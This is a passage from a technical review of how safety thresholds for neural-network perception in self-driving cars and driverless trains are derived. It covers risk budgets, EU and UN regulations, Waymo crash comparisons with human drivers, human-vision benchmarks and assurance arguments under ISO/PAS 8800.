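*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), the Commission's guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities, calls the figure "merely one example" of how to use accident data. An average over all EU traffic does not fit any particular service, so the guidance suggests comparing a robotaxi with taxis and an automated truck with trucks, under similar conditions and where possible in the same country. The average also includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a manufacturer may need a stricter limit to match a competent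 and careful driver. The guidance accepts expert judgement where suitable data don't exist, and it allows manufacturers to take into account the public's low tolerance of crashes caused by automated vehicles.

The choice of unit also affects how strict a limit is. At an average of 50 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death per 500 million kilometres, while for a shuttle bus averaging 20 km/h it is one per 200 million. A limit per hour allows the slower vehicle two and a half times as many deaths on the same route. Ciuffo and colleagues also accept rates per kilometre or per trip, so a manufacturer can choose the unit as well as the number.

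### A worked risk budget

The following illustration starts from the Commission's figure, and all its other numbers are invented. A critical encounter is one in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it detects her and brakes. Suppose that engineers allot a tenth of all accepted deaths to missed pedestrians, that one critical miss in ten is fatal, and that a car has one critical encounter per 100 hours. The limit follows in three steps:

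- 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour × 1/10 = 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from missed pedestrians;
- 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour ÷ 1/10 death per critical miss = 10⁻⁷ critical misses per hour;
- 10⁻⁷ critical misses per hour ÷ 1/100 critical encounter per hour = 10⁻⁵ misses per critical encounter.

The system may miss one pedestrian in 100,000 critical encounters.

If critical encounters are three times as frequent as assumed and three times as many misses are fatal, the limit falls to one in 900,000. If both figures are a third of the assumed values, it rises to about one in 11,000. A developer can therefore use such a budget to estimate roughly the order of magnitude of the requirement, but it is too imprecise to settle whether the limit should be 1.0 or 1.5 in 100,000.

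Unlike the other inputs, the tenth of the budget allotted to missed pedestrians is a design decision. The rest must cover every other potentially fatal failure, including missed vehicles, planning errors, brake failures and unnecessary emergency braking. If brakes are easy to make very reliable, engineers can give them a thousandth of the budget and leave more for perception. With half the budget, pedestrian detection could miss five people in 100,000 critical encounters and the whole vehicle would still meet the same limit.

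### Misses that two channels share

One miss in 100,000 is a strict requirement for a single network, so developers may want two separate channels, such as a camera with one network and a lidar with another, and have the car brake when either detects a pedestrian. If their errors are fully independent, each channel can miss about 3 in 1,000 and the pair will still meet the requirement, since 0.0032 × 0.0032 is about 10⁻⁵.

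Now suppose that both channels miss with probability p, and that a share s of each channel's misses has a common cause that blinds them both. The chance that both miss is then

s × p + ((1 − s) × p)².

The first term covers the shared misses and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. Setting the sum to 10⁻⁵ gives the highest miss probability allowed for each channel:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Highest miss probability per channel |
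|---|---|
| None | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 50,000 |
| All | 1 in 100,000 |

If only 10% of misses are shared, each channel has to be about 30 times better than if misses were fully independent. Shared misses then account for almost the whole budget, so reducing the separate ones further achieves very little. Shared misses can arise when fog weakens both a camera and a lidar, or when two networks trained on recordings from the same city are unfamiliar with the same kinds of people.

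The share of misses common to both channels is also hard to measure. If a channel misses one critical encounter in 10,000, testers need a million encounters to collect 100 misses and see how many of them the other channel also missed. At one encounter per 100 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving. Recordings of ordinary encounters are much easier to collect, but testers who use them have to assume that the channels fail together as often in critical encounters as in ordinary ones.

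Ciuffo and colleagues accept this kind of decomposition if the system's design gives the individual insufficiencies "a certain degree of statistical independence" and harm follows only when they all occur at once. They also warn that adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommend combining the numbers with qualitative arguments. The second channel also increases false braking. If each channel causes one false emergency braking per 1,000 hours, a car that brakes when either one triggers will have almost two in the same period.

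### From vehicle hazards to perception targets

The worked budget treats all critical encounters alike, although a detector may be much better in daylight than in the dark. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes setting separate requirements for different driving situations. For a pedestrian detector, these would specify a detection range, a maximum delay and a limit on uncertainty for each situation, accounting for factors such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. Each limit has to keep the resulting crash risk reasonable.

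In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) connect these requirements to hazards of the whole vehicle. They start from one hazard and the situation in which it arises, and work out which perception errors could cause it, for example missing an object within 20 metres of the car. They then count only those errors, on test data that represent that situation. Unlike ordinary recall, such a metric leaves out harmless misses, and an engineer can trace it back to the hazard. The limit on each metric still has to come from the accepted accident rate.

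*Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (Schleiss, Hagiwara et al., 2022) breaks the accepted risk down to the level of individual deep learning components. It divides the ODD into many small areas, called micro-ODDs, and tests more where the risk is higher, because testing everything is impossible. It also relates the amount of testing and the confidence in the test results to safety integrity levels.

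Suppose that 90% of critical encounters happen by day and 10% at night. A limit of one miss in 200,000 encounters by day and about one in 18,000 at night gives the same overall rate as a uniform limit of one in 100,000. Engineers might choose this split because detection is harder in night images, but a person walking at night would then be eleven times as likely to be missed in a critical encounter as a person walking by day.

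A budget can also help to reject a system. *The missing link* deals with evidence that a component is safe, while *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) also covers components that are too poor for the vehicle to meet its target. In its example, a car receives a series of distance measurements as it approaches an obstacle, and overestimates that are close in time are likely to occur together. Treating the overestimates as independent is therefore optimistic, and a system that misses the target even under that assumption has failed.

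In the worked budget, this check is easy to pass when the detector has many frames. With 20 independent chances to detect a pedestrian, it could miss her in 56% of frames and still meet the limit of one in 100,000. With only five, it would fail if it missed her in more than 10%. The check is therefore most useful for pedestrians who step out at short range, where the car has few frames in which to detect them.

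### Adding runtime checks to the calculation

A car can also guard against errors while driving, for example by slowing down when the network is uncertain or handing control to a simpler backup. Kläs and colleagues include such measures in the calculation. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when the network misses a sign and the component gives no warning that its output may be wrong. They want 99.99% confidence that the probability of such a failure is below 0.002 for each image that contains a stop sign.

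The calculation first assumes that the test data are perfect and that the system is used only in Germany. With 100,000 images of stop signs, the network passes if it misses fewer than 149. This limit is lower than the 200 misses that correspond to a rate of 0.002, to allow for luck in the choice of images. The images must also be a representative sample.

The researchers then add four complications:

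- The car may leave its intended conditions, for example by crossing into France or meeting a redesigned sign. They put this probability at 0.0005 and assume that the network always fails there.
- A runtime monitor catches 85 of about 200 dangerous failures in testing. Allowing for chance, they credit it with catching only 30%.
- Half of the use outside the intended conditions happens abroad, and a satellite position check detects 99% of that.
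- One label in 1,000 is wrong, and they assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure.

The table gives the highest failure probability that testing may indicate, with each row including the measures above it.

| What the calculation includes | With perfect labels | With label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
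| Runtime monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Satellite position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Label errors have a larger effect than any of the other complications. On test results alone, they lower the limit from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64. A developer might therefore gain more by rechecking labels than by improving the network.

The developer cannot measure some of the figures in the calculation. Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually cannot establish how often people will use the system outside its intended conditions, so experts must estimate it pessimistically. They recommend advanced detectors for unfamiliar inputs but leave them out of the calculation because no data set represents everything outside those conditions. The 0.002 is also an assumption. Kläs and colleagues suppose that a target for the whole function already exists, either from minimum endogenous mortality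 or from a positive risk balance, which requires the system to cause less harm than human drivers. The target also applies to single images, not to whole encounters.

### Railway analyses that disagree

Railways have long used risk budgets for signalling, but they do not appear to have settled on a figure for obstacle detection. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 352/2009* (2009), an earlier version of the current rules, a railway could justify a significant change by following a code of practice, comparing it with a similar system or estimating the risk explicitly. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reviews attempts to apply these principles to driverless trains and finds no accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning. Existing driverless metros are a poor comparison because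 they run in a protected environment.

The remaining approaches lead to partly different objectives. Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues (2023) explicitly estimated the risk of individual driving functions from the severity and frequency of events, and arrived at SIL 1 to SIL 2, with SIL 3 in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn extended that work and settled on a 1% probability of failure on demand, which means the system could miss one obstacle in a hundred.

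These figures use different units, and converting between them requires knowing how often a train meets a dangerous obstacle. If it meets one every 1,000 hours, a detector with a 1% chance of failing each time produces one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is the most lenient end of SIL 1. If it meets one every 100,000 hours, the same detector produces one dangerous failure per ten million hours, which is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Thomas and Conrad expect that better data on obstacle frequency could make the objectives for perception systems substantially less strict, if authorities and the public accept the data.

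Analyses that start from the human driver disagree even more. A simple approach assumes that a driver makes one error per 1,000 hours and applies that rate to the perception system. Thomas and Conrad say this leads to comparatively high safety objectives. They contrast it with an accident study by Lahneche and colleagues (2024), which reports that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time. This is plausible, since a train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, and its driver may not be able to see that far. A detector could therefore match what drivers achieve against obstacles and still perform far worse than a standard based on their general reliability would require.

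*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), an analysis of driverless freight trains, is more optimistic about the technology, concluding that the detection function deserves high confidence despite realistic uncertainties in machine learning. This finding is about whether a system can meet an objective, so it does not settle which of the competing objectives is right.

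Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) gives a more encouraging example of a risk budget, though for the parts of a driverless train other than perception. Analysts from several railways and manufacturers assigned a safety integrity level to each function, giving credit for existing protection such as the separate equipment that stops a train from speeding. The designers had assumed that the driving module needed only basic integrity, the lowest and cheapest level. The analysts could not confirm this and said that the design might have to change. Without an explicit budget, the assumption might have gone unchallenged until much later. The analysts' result still depends on their own assumption that the existing protection is fully independent of the new functions.

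### Which inputs are measured and which are chosen

In the worked budget, the frequency of critical encounters and the share that would be fatal are facts that observation could establish, though both depend on definitions and judgement. For example, somebody has to decide how close a near-collision must be to count as critical. In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues combined statistics with a survey of Serbian train drivers to judge which obstacles matter most. The share of misses common to two channels is also a fact, but before release it will usually be an estimate. The accepted accident rate and its division among functions are choices.

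Critics can therefore object that a budget is a set of choices presented as a calculation. An engineer who knows how well her detector performs could adjust the pedestrian share or the assumed independence until the detector passes, and the result would look as scientific as an honest one. The railway analyses disagree, which suggests that even careful specialists can derive very different objectives from reasonable assumptions.

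Supporters reply that explicit assumptions can be corrected. If cars turn out to have a critical encounter every 20 hours instead of every 100, the engineer changes one number and the limit becomes five times stricter. EU law already requires manufacturers to report every year on how their vehicles perform on the road, which provides some of the necessary data. Manufacturers who depart from the regulation's standard scenario parameters must also document their assumptions and support them with monitoring data.

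The reply is strong for inputs that a fleet can observe often. Under the budget's assumptions, the fleet of 1,000 vehicles described earlier would have about 100 critical encounters a day, so its operator could correct the assumed encounter frequency within weeks. But if the cars performed exactly as required, the fleet would have one critical miss about every three years and one death from a missed pedestrian about every 27 years. Mistakes about severity or shared misses could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, unless they were large enough to cause deaths early on.

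Two engineers who agreed on every measurement would still allow miss rates that differ tenfold if one accepted 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and the other 10⁻⁸. The Commission's figure, though expressed as an absolute rate, comes from the accident record of human drivers, and the regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

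## Using human performance as the yardstick

A developer can require the machine to do at least as well as the people it replaces, instead of turning human drivers' accident record into a fixed limit. This avoids having to name an acceptable number of deaths. Pedestrians already take the risk that a driver will overlook them. If a machine that overlooks them less often replaces the driver, they are better off, whatever they think of road deaths in general.

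Comparison with human drivers also shows the harm caused by delay, which an absolute limit does not. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a machine would have three. A regulator who holds the machine back until it has almost none accepts one extra injury crash for every million miles that people drive in the meantime.

Human performance can mean the crash rate of a fleet, the reactions of a model driver in a specified situation, or what people can recognise in the image a network receives. These measures lead to different thresholds, and only the last concerns perception alone.

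### Crash rates of whole fleets

A positive risk balance requires an automated system to cause less harm than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) connects this requirement with the German Ethics Commission's 2017 recommendations on automated driving. An older rule, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A system that only matched human drivers would satisfy GAMAB in that form but would not give a positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) words GAMAB more strictly, requiring the new system to exceed the existing level.

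Most of the evidence on driverless fleets comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison the company lists. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Its human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's type of vehicle, roads and locations. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent than among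 human drivers.

The fleet has since driven almost five times as far. On its safety website, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, with about three serious-injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates per million miles are:

| Area | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
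| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
| All | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A car with 2.5 such crashes per million miles would be 63% below the human rate in San Francisco but 28% above it in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city. Waymo therefore uses local data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

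Waymo acknowledges that the benchmark excludes freeways, that the cities have little snow, and that the mileage data do not allow an adjustment for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the overall reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

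The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison using crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Because 64 is a small count, chance alone gives that reduction a 95% range of roughly 60% to 76%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag reports only about 555,000 miles there, enough for two or three crashes at the overall human rate.

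IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, it found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and outcomes, and Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the lower one.

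Part of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless cars often being empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the crashes of driverless vehicles from all American operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. But 52% of the driverless cars were empty, and when they carried someone, the share of crashes with an injury rose to 44%. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries are still a public benefit, but this part of it will shrink if robotaxis spend less time empty.

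A fleet's crash rate also reflects the whole vehicle, including its lidar, planner and brakes. A developer who wants a miss rate for one camera network still has to work out the network's share of the total, which requires all the inputs of a risk budget. A new system has no fleet record before release, and collecting one requires an enormous number of miles. Waymo therefore says that its crash data do not settle whether a system is safe enough, and it makes that decision before release with a safety case.

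### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

Even a careful driver cannot avoid every crash, so UN Regulation 157 separates the crashes such a driver could prevent from those they could not. It is the first international regulation for approving an automated driving system, and it applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the regulation provides two driver models for three kinds of event: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. The automated system is expected to avoid the preventable crashes.

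One of the models is a fixed sequence. When another car cuts in, the model driver

- notices once its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane;
- takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger;
- needs another 0.75 seconds to start braking;
- reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² over the next 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car at 30 km/h starts to move into its lane. The gap shrinks by 8.3 metres a second. The model driver loses 9.6 metres before braking, 4.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and 2.4 metres before the two speeds are equal, which is 16.5 metres in total. If the gap was 17 metres when the model driver noticed the other car, the model driver just avoids a collision, and the automated system must avoid one too.

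The regulation, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires a car travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. If a car 4.5 metres long cuts into the middle of that gap, about 11 metres remain between the two cars. The model driver would then hit it at a relative speed of about 29 km/h, almost the same as without braking, so this crash counts as unpreventable.

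Under this model, an automated car with the same brakes has 1.15 seconds, or 23 frames at 20 frames a second, to detect the other car, recognise that it is changing lanes and start braking. This is an acceptance threshold for delay, based on an agreed description of a competent driver rather than an accepted accident rate. Like the braking distances calculated earlier, it does not limit how often detection may fail.

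The threshold depends on how accurately the model represents human drivers. Researchers have replayed 38 real near-crashes, in which a vehicle cut in on an American driver, replacing the driver with each of the two models. Both models behaved rather differently from the real drivers. One generally braked later and crashed in some situations that the drivers had escaped. A system held to that model could perform worse than an ordinary driver in those situations and still comply. A careful driver might also slow down as soon as she sees a slow car drifting towards her lane, but a model that reacts only after the car has moved 0.375 metres doesn't include this earlier response.

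### Careful and competent drivers in UK and UN law

Regulation 157 uses what a "competent and careful human driver" could achieve as the standard for situations that its formulas do not cover. Nearly the same words are central to UK law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles to guide decisions on which vehicles may drive themselves. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than they would otherwise be.

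A vehicle could meet only one of the two aims, making the roads safer and meeting the standard for the vehicle. If automated cars had 20% fewer crashes per mile than the traffic they replaced, but cheap travel led to 30% more miles, crashes would rise by 4%. Also, replacing drunk drivers with a machine that drives slightly worse than a careful person would make the roads safer, but the machine would not meet the standard. A government press release on WiredGov, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), describes the standard as higher than that of the average driver.

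The draft principles describe behaviour under five themes: vehicle control; hazard anticipation, perception and reaction; traffic rules; interaction with other road users; and adaptation to road conditions. The government published them for consultation on 17 June 2026 and took responses until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. The UK therefore has its legal standard but not yet the detailed principles for applying it.

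In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving in general, whereas Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists one as UN Regulation 185, which governs the approval of vehicles from cars to heavy trucks. The other is a global technical regulation, which takes effect through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

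UN News (2026) reported that automated driving systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft of the global technical regulation also required freedom from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could therefore not defend a dangerous system merely by showing that human drivers are equally dangerous. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning that will need continued refinement.

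### What people can see in the same image

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. This gives a way to decide how much fog or frost a network should be able to cope with, which neither a crash rate nor a braking model shows, and it needs no accident data.

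The researchers altered photographs, some with cars and some without, with eight effects, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. To compare effects on one scale, they scored the visual change in each picture from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1. For each effect they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. About 2,000 people recruited online took part. A participant saw an image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The main image collection alone produced 80,000 answers.

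The researchers then found the amount of visual change at which people's accuracy dropped significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. Up to that level, a network's accuracy on frosted images must be no lower than on the originals. A second requirement is consistency, which can be checked without correct labels. Up to a visual change of 0.91, the network must keep its original answer as often as it does when the frost is barely visible.

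None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. In the frost test, ResNet50, a widely used network, was right about 99.6% of the time on the original images and 99.1% on the frosted ones, so its errors roughly doubled. The accuracy of another network, which worked with much smaller images, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

Some of the failures are less clear than they sound. With added noise, ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the upper end of the estimate,

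0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points,

would have had to be zero or less. The network failed because the test could not rule out a loss, although the observed loss might have been chance. On a few effects, the best networks even kept their answers slightly more often than the requirement demanded, but not by enough to establish it with 95% confidence. The burden of proof is on the network, which is sensible for a safety requirement, but "not shown to be as robust as people" is a weaker finding than "less robust than people".

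The accuracy requirement also compares a network's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals. In the paper's illustration, a network passes by classifying one in three original images and one in three altered images correctly. A developer would need a separate limit on errors on unaltered images, which the experiment does not supply. The tolerated range depends on the images too, and with smaller ones people coped with frost only up to 0.61. Hu and colleagues showed each photograph for a fifth of a second to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver watches a moving scene for several seconds. People would probably tolerate more frost with more time, so the requirement may be too lenient for a car. Hu and colleagues left object detection for later work.

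Within these limits, the method lets a developer test whether a perception component is as good as a person before any vehicle is on the road, which a fleet comparison cannot do. Its weakness is that it covers only what humans can see. The test would leave out a pedestrian in dark clothing whom no driver could see at night, even though a better sensor would be worth having in that case.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

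The public may not accept self-driving cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered for self-driving cars and others for cars with human drivers. By comparing the risk levels at which the two were equally acceptable, the researchers concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of that in present traffic.

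The worked risk budget allows pedestrian detection to miss one person in 100,000 critical encounters. Making the budget four to five times stricter would lower the limit to one in 400,000 to 500,000, and making it a hundred times stricter would lower it to one in ten million. Waymo reports that its cars are 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury crashes. That would meet the four- to fivefold demand, if people judge injury crashes as they judged the risks in the survey, but it is far below the hundredfold one.

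Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants in total and offered a psychological explanation. Most people think they drive better than average, and many distrust algorithms. To people who think they drive much more safely than average, a car that only matches the average seems less safe than driving themselves. The researchers warned that demands based on such beliefs could delay a technology that saves lives.

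Survey answers are therefore weak grounds for an acceptance threshold. They come from imagined choices, and buyers' overconfidence in their own driving does not justify exposing pedestrians to human drivers for longer than necessary. The demand for a margin over human performance still has some basis, because people may reasonably accept more risk from driving they control than from a company's software, and pedestrians did not choose the software.

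### Which drivers to compare with, and who bears the risk

Drunk and reckless drivers make the human average easier to beat, a problem the Commission already recognises in its guidance. Streetsblog NYC calls the human bar "way too low" in a headline. If impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and have 40% of the crashes, the remaining drivers crash at 63% of the average rate (0.60 / 0.95). A machine 30% safer than average would then have a positive risk balance but still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver.

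Waymo replies that the whole driving population is the right comparison for judging how its cars change the present situation. It adds that separate crash rates for drunk and sober drivers are hard to calculate, because police record how many crashes involve drunk drivers but nobody records how many miles they drive. For simulated tests, the company uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Both points are sound, and they suggest using the whole population to measure the effect on public safety and the attentive driver to decide whether a machine handles a given situation acceptably.

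The benchmark also changes over time, because newer cars with automatic braking crash less. A system that is safer than today's traffic may not be safer than traffic ten years from now, so an authority has to decide whether an approved system must meet the newer benchmark.

A good average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose that human drivers in a city have ten crashes while merging and two with pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars. A machine that halves the merging crashes but doubles the pedestrian crashes has nine in total instead of twelve. This is a positive risk balance, although twice as many pedestrians are hit. If human drivers around schools have four merging crashes and six with hidden pedestrians, the same machine would have fourteen crashes there instead of ten.

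*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against relying on a national death rate and asks whether vulnerable road users bear more of the risk. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, told the UK government that comparing totals can mask important differences. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the German Ethics Commission discussed the related difficulty of weighing different kinds of harm against each other. Establishing a positive risk balance requires a judgement about how bad a broken leg is compared with a death, for example, which crash statistics do not provide.

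Waymo's data show no such shift towards people outside the car. Injury crashes were less frequent than in the human benchmark by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. However, front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of the fleet's injury crashes (88 of roughly 180), compared with about a sixth in the benchmark. This might point to a new kind of error, if the cars are braking for things that are not there and being hit from behind.

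Human-driven vehicles in rear-end crashes strike another vehicle as often as they are struck. In Jang's analysis of the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle only about once for every eight times they were struck. Abrupt braking could produce that ratio, but so could better monitoring of the car in front. If driverless cars often stopped without reason, they should have been stationary at impact more often than human-driven cars in these crashes, but Jang found that they were not. This finding doesn't rule out hard braking while the car is still moving.

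Apparent new errors can also be artefacts of the data. In Jang's first count, severe reversing crashes seemed ten times as common among driverless vehicles as among human-driven ones. The count included every crash after which a vehicle was towed, and operators tow driverless cars whenever the software cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted a tow only if it was the other vehicle's, no severe reversing crashes remained.

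Supporters of a comparative criterion can answer the distribution problem by requiring both that total harm falls and that no group of road users is worse off than with human drivers. The second requirement is hard to check with crash data. Waymo's fleet had seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, far too few to compare children with adults or wheelchair users with people on foot. Developers can measure how well a detector recognises each group much earlier, using labelled test images. To learn whether human drivers have the same weaknesses, researchers would have to show people the same images, as Hu and colleagues did with images of cars.

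## Arguing each case without a general number

Supporters of assurance arguments doubt that one perception system's threshold will suit another. SMIRK, an emergency brake that Swedish researchers built to run in a simulator, illustrates why. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) allows the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians per frame within 50 metres, but limits it to one false pedestrian per 1,000 images. The paper rates a missed pedestrian as easy to control, because the driver can still brake, and a needless emergency stop as almost impossible to control. A driverless car has no driver to make up for a miss, so the same 7% would be much harder to defend there, even with an identical network.

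In the worked risk budget, the limit on misses varied widely with the frequency and severity of critical encounters, which is another reason to doubt a general number. If a committee set one miss rate for every car, it would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Supporters of assurance arguments therefore want developers to set their own thresholds, write down why these are sufficient for their system and its ODD, and let others challenge the reasoning.

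Even within one system, a result may not carry over from one condition to another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with lidar detectors that discard any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. They chose each cut-off to keep the share of wrong detections among the remaining ones, averaged over frames, below a limit, then applied it unchanged under different conditions. When they treated every frame as independent, some cut-offs that met the limit at short range exceeded it at long range, and some that met it in clear weather exceeded it in rain. But frames from the same recording are not independent, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, their two public data sets contained too few to confirm whether the cut-offs met the limit. They conclude that a target met in one condition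 counts as evidence in another only after a test there.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance argument connects claims, which are statements that could turn out to be false, with evidence such as test reports and calculations. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claims. For a pedestrian detector, part of it might look like this:

- Main claim: the risk that the car hits a pedestrian is acceptable on rural roads in daylight.
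- Claim A: for this car, a per-frame miss rate of 7% within 50 metres is low enough.
- Claim B: the network's miss rate under these conditions is at most 7%.

A test report can support claim B but not claim A, which needs evidence about the car's brakes, its tracking software and its driver. A developer who publishes only a score leaves claim A unstated, whereas one who writes an assurance argument states it explicitly, so a reviewer can check whether any evidence supports it.

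The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving companies to show how they would meet them. They reasoned that the people who build and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules can fall behind the technology. Offshore oil production and the railways later adopted safety cases after major accidents of their own. Deep learning also changes quickly, so the argument against detailed rules fits it well.

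### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

Many safety cases also rely on the rule that developers must make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Even after reaching a threshold, a developer must add any further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a thermal camera costs €200 per car in a fleet of 100,000 and would prevent two pedestrian deaths over the fleet's life. That is €10 million per death prevented. If the authorities value preventing a death at €3 million and regard three times that amount as the most they can reasonably demand, the developer may leave the camera out. If the camera's price falls to €100, the cost is €5 million per death prevented and the developer must fit it. The requirement becomes stricter as technology gets cheaper, without a committee revising a miss rate.

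ALARP is not enough by itself, because a developer might take every practicable measure and still have a network that misses one stop sign in 200, which would probably be too dangerous for a driverless car. Engineers therefore normally combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever an improvement would cost. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a similar combination, in which a risk assessment of the whole system helps determine the tolerable risk and guides the design towards fewer hazards.

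The upper limit must be based on a reference such as an accepted accident rate or the performance of human drivers. Assurance arguments do not rely on a general miss rate for networks, but they still depend on a judgement about how much harm the whole vehicle may cause.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO also declined to set general numbers in ISO/PAS 8800, its 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. The introduction says that detailed requirements for the process or the product are not possible, because AI has so many applications with different safety requirements and the technology is changing so quickly. The document instead concentrates on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument". It leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the accident rate used to set a network's threshold has to come from outside the document.

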